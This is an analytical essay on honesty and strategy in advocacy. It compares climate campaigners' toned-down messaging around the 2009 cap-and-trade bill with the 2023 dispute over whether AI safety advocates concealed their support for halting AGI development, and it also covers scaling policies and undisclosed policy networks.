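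Hansen blamed professional incentives. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he believed they got grants more easily. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group and criticized the paper at a workshop.

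His main example was the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. It left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the scientists who wrote it did not think they could estimate it. They disclosed the omission in the report, but it still misled readers, who saw a modest number, and journalists, who wrote that the forecast had come down.

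To show how different the answer could be, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets add one centimeter to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that the amount doubles every decade. The total would reach about five meters by 2095, with half of it arriving in the last ten years, so observers would see little sign of it until late. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, and in the early 2020s the ice sheets were still adding only about a centimeter per decade. But the IPCC has since raised the top of its likely range to about a meter. Hansen seems to have been right that the 2007 number was too low, though his own was probably much too high.

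Hansen thought governments trusted the IPCC because it was cautious, so he did not want it to become bolder. He asked the National Academy of Sciences to write a separate report in plain language.

### Do climate scientists underestimate?

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, a group of historians and scientists, examined whether past predictions showed the reticence Hansen had described. For *Climate change prediction*, they reviewed earlier comparisons between forecasts and outcomes, and interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on the Antarctic ice. They concluded that climate scientists leaned toward cautious estimates, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama".

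| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| IPCC, 2001: range for global temperature | Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the range |
| Models in the IPCC's 2007 report: decline of summer sea ice in the Arctic | The ice shrank faster than in any of the models |
| IPCC, 1990: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than the central predictions |
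| NASA, 1992: an Arctic ozone hole could open that spring | It did not |

The ozone warning shows how scientists may learn caution. NASA had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical, and its warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and the hole did not form. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf to promote a political agenda. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often more dire than those in IPCC reports.

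Brysse and colleagues argue that critics' attacks cannot fully explain scientists' caution. They point to geologists in the 1980s who resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the answer. They argue that scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a frightening result than a reassuring one.

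There is fairly good evidence of a lean toward caution, but less for this explanation of it. The study draws on only a handful of reviews, several of which used much the same data, and much of the result comes from sea level. The IPCC may have left out fast-moving ice simply because it had no good model of it. The researchers admit that other explanations could contribute. They also concentrated on the IPCC's volumes on physical science. In a different volume of the 2007 report, the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a dramatic and baseless claim that it retracted in 2010.

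Temperature forecasts, which matter most in public debate, have been fairly accurate. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, made this point in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, writing that scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. So a policymaker who suspects understatement has good reason to raise the official estimates for ice and sea level, but much less reason to raise those for temperature.

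### The stolen emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone stole more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted them online. In the most notorious email, from 1999, unit director Phil Jones wrote about using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

The "decline" in Jones's email was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. Scientists use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but after about 1960 some of the trees indicate cooling while thermometers show warming. In a graph for the cover of a report, Jones replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings and did not say so on the graph. Researchers had discussed the discrepancy openly in journals, so he was not concealing it from other scientists, but a lay reader would have thought that the trees and the thermometers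 agreed. In 2010, an inquiry commissioned by his university found that the honesty of Jones and his colleagues was not in doubt. It also called the graph misleading and criticized them for resisting requests for their data.

In a national survey around the end of 2009, the Yale researcher Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that about three in ten Americans had heard of the emails, and roughly half of those said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss of trust was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, many of whom were already doubtful.

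The effect on the whole public was much smaller. In a 2010 survey by Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford, only 9% of Americans both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Belief in global warming did drop sharply in this period, but mostly before the theft. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, a month before the emails became public. The recession and the growing hostility of Republican politicians are more likely causes. Researchers have since used experiments to isolate how advocacy affects scientists' credibility, which surveys taken during a political fight can't do.

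### A coalition with industry

The largest American environmental groups had meanwhile chosen to negotiate with politicians and companies. Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, had argued since 1986 that environmentalists should work with business instead of only suing it. In 1990 this approach produced an acid rain law, signed by a Republican president, that cut pollution for less money than expected. Krupp and others hoped to repeat the success with carbon dioxide.

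The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), announced in January 2007, brought together more than two dozen large companies and several environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives took part in the bargaining. The members were trying to write a bill that industry could accept, on the theory that the companies would then bring Republican votes.

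The bill they wanted would set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Suppose two power plants emit 100 tons each, and the government gives each plant 80 one-ton permits. Plant A can cut its emissions for $10 a ton, while plant B has older equipment and would pay $50.

| | Without trading | With trading at $30 a permit |
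|---|---|---|
| Plant A | Cuts 20 tons for $200 | Cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells 20 permits for $600 |
| Plant B | Cuts 20 tons for $1,000 | Cuts nothing and buys 20 permits for $600 |
| Total cost of the cuts | $1,200 | $400 |
| Total emissions | 160 tons | 160 tons |

Both plants gain by trading, and the air is just as clean. In later years the government issues fewer permits and emissions fall further.

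USCAP's environmentalists compromised on two main points. One was how to distribute the permits. If the government auctioned the 160 permits in the example at $30 each, it would raise $4,800, which it could return to households to cover their higher energy bills. If it gave the permits away, the plants would keep that value. President Barack Obama had wanted to auction all of them, but the bill that reached the House would have given away about 85% at first.

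The other concession was on offsets, which let a company pay somebody else to reduce emissions. Plant B might keep emitting 100 tons and pay a landowner to preserve a forest that would release 20 tons if it were cut down. If nobody was going to cut it down, the payment prevents no emissions, and the plants' 180 tons exceed the cap. The House bill allowed up to two billion tons of offsets a year, when the country emitted about seven billion.

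Skocpol (2013), a Harvard political scientist and the most thorough critic of this strategy, points out in *Naming the Problem* that companies and environmental groups did not bargain as equals. A company could negotiate for a favorable bill inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against any bill at all. The environmental groups could not do the same. They had staked their reputations on a deal, so they kept making concessions. Their support for the final bill was a clear case of second-best advocacy, since they thought that a weak cap was better than none and that Congress could tighten it later.

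### Jobs, energy and security

The coalition's supporters also moderated what they told the public. At a retreat in the summer of 2008, the Environmental Defense Fund's communications director reported that people cared more about jobs, gas prices and their families than about the climate. Skocpol says this was obvious and expensive to learn. Consultants advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and dependence on foreign oil. The Clean Energy Works campaign, which began in the summer of 2009, spent about $50 million on advertising and promoted the bill as "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security".

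The slogan was selective emphasis. It also drew attention to family budgets, which was risky because a cap on carbon works by making dirty energy more expensive. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and told families it could cost them $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the average cost in 2020 would be about $175 per household. But supporters gave the public little reason to pay even that, because they hardly mentioned the danger the bill was meant to reduce. In a May 2009 poll, just 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

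In *Why Green Jobs Couldn't Sell The Climate Bill*, Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests another reason for the climate bill's failure. During a recession, people who have jobs worry about keeping them. A promise that the economy will gain jobs overall does not reassure a coal miner or anyone else whose job is at risk.

It is unclear whether a blunter campaign would have done better. Nobody ran one on the same scale, and the public did not want expensive legislation of any kind. But the softer message clearly frustrated the people who had to deliver it. "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it," one environmental leader told Skocpol in 2012.

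### The House passes a bill and the Senate does not

The House of Representatives' passage of the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill on June 26, 2009, was the most that moderation achieved in Congress. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The margin was so thin that the concessions to coal and farming districts were probably necessary.

Passing the bill was harder in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and several Democrats from coal and oil states would never support it. In August members of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, shouted down Democrats at town hall meetings. In January 2010 a Republican won the late Edward Kennedy's Senate seat in Massachusetts. The coalition had counted on John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, but he faced a primary challenge from the right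 and dropped the issue. Lindsey Graham, the last Republican negotiator, withdrew in late April.

A few days before Graham withdrew, an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Democrats first thought the spill would help them sell clean energy, according to *The Policy Buffet, Part 5* (2010), from Columbia's Earth Institute. But the spill wrecked one of their bargains, because the negotiators had been offering more offshore drilling to win votes from oil states. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

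### Skocpol and her critics

Skocpol argues that the coalition lost because insiders bargained over the bill while nobody organized the public behind it. She compares the climate bill with health care reform, which also came up under Obama during the recession and the Tea Party protests, but passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built a network called Health Care for America Now, with $47 million and local unions and community groups in dozens of states. When the government-run insurance plan it wanted proved impossible, the network dropped that demand and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. Climate campaigners had at least as much money but spent it on experts, negotiations and television, so they had no comparable organization to push their bill when it stalled.

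She also thinks the coalition should have seen that it had lost Republican support. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress each year on their votes. In 1990 the average Democrat scored 29 points higher than the average Republican, and by 2000 the gap was 63.5 points. Business leaders could no longer deliver Republican votes because Republicans had become more afraid of their own primary voters and of conservative donors.

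Her report annoyed many of the people who had worked on the bill. They offered several other explanations:

- **Bad luck.** David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, agreed with much of the report. But he thought that the bill would have passed without the filibuster or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy.
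- **The Senate's rules.** Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame for the Death of the Climate Bill?* put the 60-vote requirement first. It added that campaigners who preferred other policies had divided the bill's supporters and given wavering senators an excuse.
- **Republican opposition.** George Voinovich, a former Republican senator, told Time, "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." On this view no strategy could have found 60 votes in 2009.
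- **Execution.** Eric Pooley, in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, accepted that environmentalists had failed to prepare for the Tea Party, but he rejected the claim that their strategy was to blame. Pooley had written the history of the campaign on which Skocpol relied, and by then he worked for the Environmental Defense Fund.

In the coalition's defense, Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) fairly pointed out that hardly any political analysts had predicted the Tea Party either. That excuses the coalition's surprise in 2009, but the voting scores had been public for years.

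Skocpol answered some of these objections in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*. One critic, Joe Romm, believed that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. She replied that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. So the filibuster was partly a choice by senators who did not want to vote on the bill and felt no pressure at home to do so.

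The comparison with health care is not very convincing. When the Senate first passed the health bill, Democrats had 60 votes and needed only to keep them together, and local groups in Democratic districts were well suited to helping with that. The climate bill needed Republican votes, as Skocpol acknowledges, because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. A popular movement would have had to change minds in West Virginia or win over Republican primary voters, and it is hard to believe anyone could have done either by 2010.

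Skocpol is right that USCAP was wrong to rely on business, and that its concessions gained nothing in the Senate. She has not shown that pressure from outside Congress would have succeeded. She is more convincing when she argues that organizing supporters helps in the long run, because a movement still has them after a defeat, while USCAP's members were left with a blueprint that nobody wanted.

For the next attempt, she recommended taxing carbon and returning 75% to 80% of the revenue to citizens in annual checks, so they could see what they gained. She also urged reformers to build alliances with unions, churches and community groups in time for the next political opening, "perhaps in 2017".

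### Climate law after 2010

The opening came five years later than that. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes. They used the budget procedure that senators had refused to use in 2009. The law put no general price on carbon but offered tax credits to companies and households that bought or produced clean energy, so its supporters could promise benefits without defending higher bills. They also named it after inflation, which worried voters.

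People have drawn different lessons from it. In *Event Debrief*, the political scientist Leah Stokes contrasts it with the "insider strategy" of 2009, which had failed to build a broad enough coalition. *Washington Monthly* credits an insider effort by Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote the Democrats needed. Manchin assembled companies and environmental groups behind the bill, which muted business opposition. Both accounts can be right, because corporate allies were useful once the Democrats had the votes to pass a bill alone and no longer expected business to bring them Republicans.

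Skocpol had written of the health care law that a framework, once enacted, "is hard to undo". That law survived a Republican repeal attempt in 2017, but Congress dismantled much of the climate law three years after passing it. In July 2025 Trump signed a budget act that ended the tax credits for electric cars that September. It also ended the credits for wind and solar farms unless developers started building by July 4, 2026, or finished by the end of 2027. Much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts, and some House Republicans had asked their leaders to protect the credits. Nearly all of them voted for the act anyway; as in 2010, local business interests did not outweigh party loyalty.

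Checks to households might not have lasted longer than credits to companies. Canada tried something close to Skocpol's plan, a charge on fuel with regular payments to families. Most families got back more than they paid in direct charges, but many never noticed. In 2025 a Liberal government abolished the charge for consumers because it had become so unpopular.

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. States and environmental groups sued. In 2010 Senate negotiators had been willing to give up the agency's authority over these gases in exchange for a cap, which infuriated groups to the left of USCAP. The bill failed, and the agency kept its authority. The Obama and Biden administrations used it to issue regulations that their successors could reverse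 without asking Congress. A cap written into law would have been harder to remove, though the fate of the 2022 tax credits suggests it would not have been safe.

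## The 2023 dispute over whether AI safety advocates hid their beliefs

Campaigners for the 2009 climate bill hardly mentioned the climate because they thought voters cared more about jobs. In October 2023, members of the AI safety movement began arguing in public about whether their colleagues were making a similar choice, and whether it amounted to lying. The movement's access to governments was near its peak, with Sunak about to host the summit at Bletchley Park and Biden about to sign his executive order, so people who toned down their views had a lot of influence to protect.

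Leahy and Alfour (2023) started the argument with an essay titled *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They ran Conjecture, an AI company in London, and had been asking researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. They wrote that too many people told them a halt would be great but wasn't feasible, and that they would push for something feasible instead. By their account, these people said that asking for a halt would make them look extreme and hurt the feasible proposal, so they would be tactical about what they said without lying outright.

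Leahy and Alfour thought this was both wrong and self-defeating. They argued as follows:

1. Many people in the movement believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress toward AGI, and that otherwise there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. They don't say so in public. They speak up much more for milder measures, most recently "responsible scaling policies", under which AI companies keep building more powerful models but promise to add precautions as they go.
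3. Politicians and journalists hear the endorsement and conclude that the experts who worry most about AI see an acceptable way to continue.
4. People who conceal what they believe, when they could foresee that this will mislead others, are lying, whatever their intention.
5. This raises the cost of honesty for everyone else, because anyone who does call for a halt now looks like a crank whom even the worried experts reject.

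Leahy and Alfour gave examples of the last step from their own experience. They wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had used his company's scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of scaling policies, had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Companies that wanted to race ahead then quoted such statements against Leahy and Alfour in meetings. The two wrote that people who complained about the narrow Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable opinion, were themselves setting its limits.

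They also made the harsher accusation that people who hid their views to keep their influence were "lying for personal gain". They singled out Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, for "the loudest silence". They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, to announce together that AGI progress should stop, so that employees and leaders of AI companies who agreed could safely repeat it. They admitted that anyone who spoke up would suffer for it personally at first.

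Most of their evidence came from private conversations, which readers couldn't check. But they said that anyone accused of hiding support for a halt could easily disprove the charge by stating that support publicly in writing.

### What became of scaling policies

Under a responsible scaling policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would require stronger precautions. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. The company then can't proceed until it has filters that block such requests and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model.

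Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels and left the higher levels largely undefined because it was too early to know what they should contain. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Supporters could therefore describe the policy as a pause that would begin when tests showed it was needed. Leahy and Alfour saw it as permission for a company to keep building under rules it had written itself and could change.

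Anthropic did rewrite them on February 24, 2026, when it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed the change to Business Insider and blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed as successes that the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards against biological weapons, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months, and that the same principles had influenced laws in California and New York. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests were too ambiguous to prove a crossing, and Washington had lost interest in regulation.

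Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The reasoning is that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic does not yet match them. It remains free to pause at other times.

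The new policy faced a test within months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI research. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and grew out of ARC, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

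In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced the pause in general release, but not a pause in development. He wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wanted to slow it down. Leahy and Alfour had claimed that many heads of AI companies privately favored a halt, but Amodei isn't one of them if he means what he writes.

The withdrawn promise supports Leahy and Alfour's distrust of scaling policies more than their accusation of lying. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies, treats the change as a question of trust and notes that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. But people who praised the policy in 2023 may have believed in it. They told legislators that at least one company would stop if its safeguards fell behind, and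 that was the company's official policy for more than two years.

### The replies

In the most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter accused them of trying to win the argument by definition. The commenter argued that hiding a belief can mislead people and is perhaps as bad as lying, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie. Calling it one, the commenter said, forced the other side to defend something that sounded indefensible.

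Alfour explained in a later essay that he used "lying" to mean communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes omission and misdirection. He accepted that people can lie in this sense by accident and that some lies are justified. He was probably right that many advocates had lied by this broad definition, but he had also given up much of the reason for condemning them, because people despise liars mostly for meaning to deceive.

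The same commenter argued that advocating a second-best policy can be honest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. Likewise, a person can think that a perfect society would pause and still sincerely support scaling policies in this one.

The comparison with wage campaigns is less helpful for AI because legislators assume different things in the two cases. When a union asks for $15 an hour, they assume it would accept $20. When a researcher praised a scaling policy in 2023, few would have guessed that the researcher wanted scaling to stop altogether. A researcher who wanted a halt and never said so left them with a false impression. One who had called for a halt in print and then discussed scaling policies in the meeting was much closer to the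 union asking for $15.

All this matters only for people who wanted a halt, and many of the accused said they didn't. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, but he thought this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Others who knew the accused organizations said that many people there thought regulation short of a halt could bring the risk below 10%. One commenter thought that scaling policies could bring it below 5% if a regulator enforced them well, partly by stopping development when the evidence called for it. People with these views could honestly refuse to sign the sentence Leahy and Alfour wanted them to sign.

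The phrase "in a saner world" contributed to the dispute. One defender of scaling policies readily said they would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for fifty years. But a real attempt at a halt might fail, or push the research into secret projects and countries with looser rules. Someone who would press the button can therefore oppose an actual moratorium without hiding their beliefs.

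The accused had also been fairly open about the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". When people kept quiet, it was usually about what to do. One commenter defended this by comparing AI with climate change, arguing that climate scientists had helped by saying the problem was real, but that pressing them to endorse a shrinking economy had hurt the cause. Schneider had similarly wanted scientists to keep facts apart from recommendations, but he also told Congress what he would do about the climate and labeled it as his own opinion. AI safety advocates could likewise recommend policies and label them as their own opinions.

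Some critics cared more about how the attack was made. One of Christiano's colleagues argued that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without strong evidence, because you can't discuss anything with people once you treat their words as tactics. The accusers had also not been fully open themselves. That month, an anonymous group called ControlAI was campaigning in London against scaling policies. Its website named the director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, only after people complained.

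### Hidden affiliations in Washington

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington after working at Conjecture for half a year, agreed with much of the essay but disliked its tone. They published a long conversation about it, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and Jimenez, 2023).

Jimenez used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but had become more sympathetic to people who work with government. She had heard secondhand of someone who lost credibility in a congressional office after mentioning extinction there. Other staffers told her that the subject wouldn't go over well. It also takes a long time to explain how the idea of an AI takeover leads to a particular clause in a bill. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and then talk about terrorists, biological weapons and hacking, which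 she also believed were real risks and could connect more directly to the policy.

She thought this gave listeners a distorted idea of what the speaker considers important and kept them from hearing how worried the speaker is. Advocates who say that AI has great potential and great risks, and that the country must balance innovation and safety, may not be saying anything false, but they don't sound like people who think we might all die. She doubted that officials who heard them would take even a 10% chance of extinction seriously.

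Habryka sympathized with the difficulty of explaining, since his own contractors and donors often misunderstood what he did despite his efforts. He had much less sympathy for people who asked others to conceal their ties to effective altruism. He had heard from several people in Washington that members of the movement were recruiting one another into important policy jobs, asking everyone to play down how well they knew each other, and punishing people who talked about it. Jimenez had encountered a milder version outside Washington. A few people had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and they wanted her to do the same, so she would look disloyal if she told the truth.

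Habryka thought such secrecy had become much harder to justify after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because the public now had a good reason to ask who was connected to whom. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known donors in effective altruism and had committed an enormous fraud. He had also lobbied hard in Washington, and Habryka said he could not clearly distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those others in the movement were still using.

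Habryka feared that people would eventually discover a close-knit group with a shared ideology and surprising power in government. Unable to tell who belonged to it, they would suspect everyone, and he compared the likely reaction to McCarthyism. The atomic scientists went through something like this in the late 1940s, although most of them had concealed nothing. Sacks did attack the movement as a shadow network in November 2025. He opposed the regulation it wanted and would probably have attacked it anyway, but concealed ties made his story easier to believe.

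Jimenez thought some of the stigma was unfair. Journalists tended to mention FTX and leave out that effective altruists had, in her view, thought more deeply about catastrophic AI risk than anyone else. As a compromise, she suggested that people needn't bring up their affiliations but should answer honestly when asked and never ask others to cover for them. Habryka set a higher bar for active concealment. He thought it was fine for gay people in a hostile society or dissidents under a dictatorship, who had good reason to expect terrible treatment, but not for an adviser who expected only an awkward conversation.

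Their most contentious example was Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked a panel about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka took this as an evasion because the senator had raised the subject himself. Others thought Matheny was answering the question about timing, to which "I don't know" is an honest reply. He could easily have added that he took the danger seriously. But he was not hiding his views from Congress in general, since he later urged a House committee to address long-term risks from AI and recommended licensing.

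That detail about Matheny comes from Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Politico story that had exposed the network earlier in October. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI.

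The arrangement was legal, and other groups fund congressional fellows too. Much of it was also public. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy's site said that they would help draft legislation. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, which goes further than most of what Bordelon found. His best evidence of concealment was about smaller things:

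- Horizon's director said that the program did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a 2022 document from Open Philanthropy said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed ideological diversity, and the passage no longer appeared on Horizon's own page.
- Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had shared a licensing proposal with about forty congressional staffers. He asked the recipients of an email to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final.
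- David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to give any profits to charity, and a spokesman denied that money influenced the group's work. Even if the spokesman was right, a senator weighing a licensing bill that might favor Anthropic would want to know that the fellow explaining it drew a salary from one of Anthropic's early backers.

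Most of the critics Bordelon interviewed complained, contrary to Leahy and Alfour, that the network talked about extinction too much and drew attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Both complaints could be true, because advocates could warn openly of catastrophe while asking only for licensing. The warnings sometimes worked. After hearing Alstott and others testify in September, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". He is only one senator, but his reaction suggests that some advocates overestimated how badly such a warning would go.

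Habryka and Jimenez were both glad that the story had come out, and Jimenez thought it had done little harm to people's work so far. They discussed publishing their own account of the movement's network in Washington, with names. But Habryka had promised to keep too many secrets to write it freely, and he expected to make a lot of enemies if they published, while Jimenez worried about wrecking good plans.

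They also discussed Conjecture's own record. According to Habryka, Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism would make diplomacy with the company harder. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is right, Alfour knew from experience how tempting it is to suppress public criticism for the sake of private diplomacy, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

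### How one person's silence can stop a chain

Habryka's fear of making enemies shows how people can agree with one another and still say nothing. Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains how this silence can last. People weigh what they would lose by speaking against what they lose by pretending, and they lose less by speaking as more people do it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described this kind of chain reaction in 1978, and Kuran used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone.

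Suppose ten researchers all privately want a halt to AGI. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. Ana's threshold is 0, Ben's is 1, Carla's is 2, and so on up to the tenth person, who waits for the other nine. Ana speaks first, which is enough for Ben. Now two people have spoken, which is enough for Carla, and eventually all ten have called for a halt.

Suppose Ben were slightly more nervous and waited for two people to speak instead of one. Ana would still speak, but nobody would follow her, because nobody else has a threshold of 1. The other nine people would be as brave as before, and all ten would still want a halt, but a legislator would hear only from Ana, who would seem eccentric.

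| | Thresholds | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
| Ben waits for two people | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Only Ana |
| Ben waits for two, but Carla speaks regardless | 0, 2, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
| Original group, but every second person opposes a halt | 0, –, 2, –, 4, –, 6, –, 8, – | Only Ana |

The second row illustrates Leahy and Alfour's complaint. If a respected organization calls a moratorium extreme, it makes many people like Ben a little more nervous, which can be enough to silence nearly everyone. The third row illustrates what they hoped a joint announcement by ARC and Open Philanthropy would do, and why Nate Soares later urged people to speak with courage. Habryka thought something like this had already happened in 2023. For years, he said, the movement's policy experts had told others to keep quiet about extinction,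 and the subject got serious attention in government only after people ignored that advice and published open letters. He admitted that the release of ChatGPT might explain that attention instead.

The model fails if people's private views differ. In the last row, five of the ten, including Ben, don't want a halt, so they have nothing to reveal. Ana again speaks alone, and an outsider couldn't tell this case from the second row. But if all ten were candid, only five would call for a halt, and the other five would oppose it. Leahy and Alfour wrote as though the movement resembled the second row. The replies suggest that it was closer to the last, with some people hiding their views and others disagreeing. If the five opponents gave in to pressure to sign a call for a halt, they would be falsifying their preferences too.

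In the model, speaking also gets safer as more people do it, but a larger group may attract more determined opponents. People also notice what happens to those who speak, not just how many do. During the dispute, ControlAI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%. Some people saw this as a fair use of an expert's estimate, while others saw it as an attack on him. A researcher who agreed with the second group would have learned that giving an honest number in public could expose them to similar attacks. Critics likewise warned that using Amodei's statements about extinction against his company's policy would discourage other executives from making such statements. Defenders replied that people who might be endangering everyone owe the public an honest answer, whatever their opponents do with it.

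### A political bloc with watchdogs

Leahy and Alfour wanted each person to be honest, but an honest person can still belong to a political network that conceals a good deal. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025), Raymond Arnold, one of Habryka's colleagues at LessWrong, proposed a way to organize politically without such concealment.

Arnold had recently given $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had already passed an AI safety bill. He was comfortable with that donation. But a few years earlier he had given to another candidate, Carrick Flynn, mostly because Flynn was an effective altruist, and that donation had made him uneasy. At the time FTX money was plentiful, and people openly said they could get some by claiming to care about the right causes.

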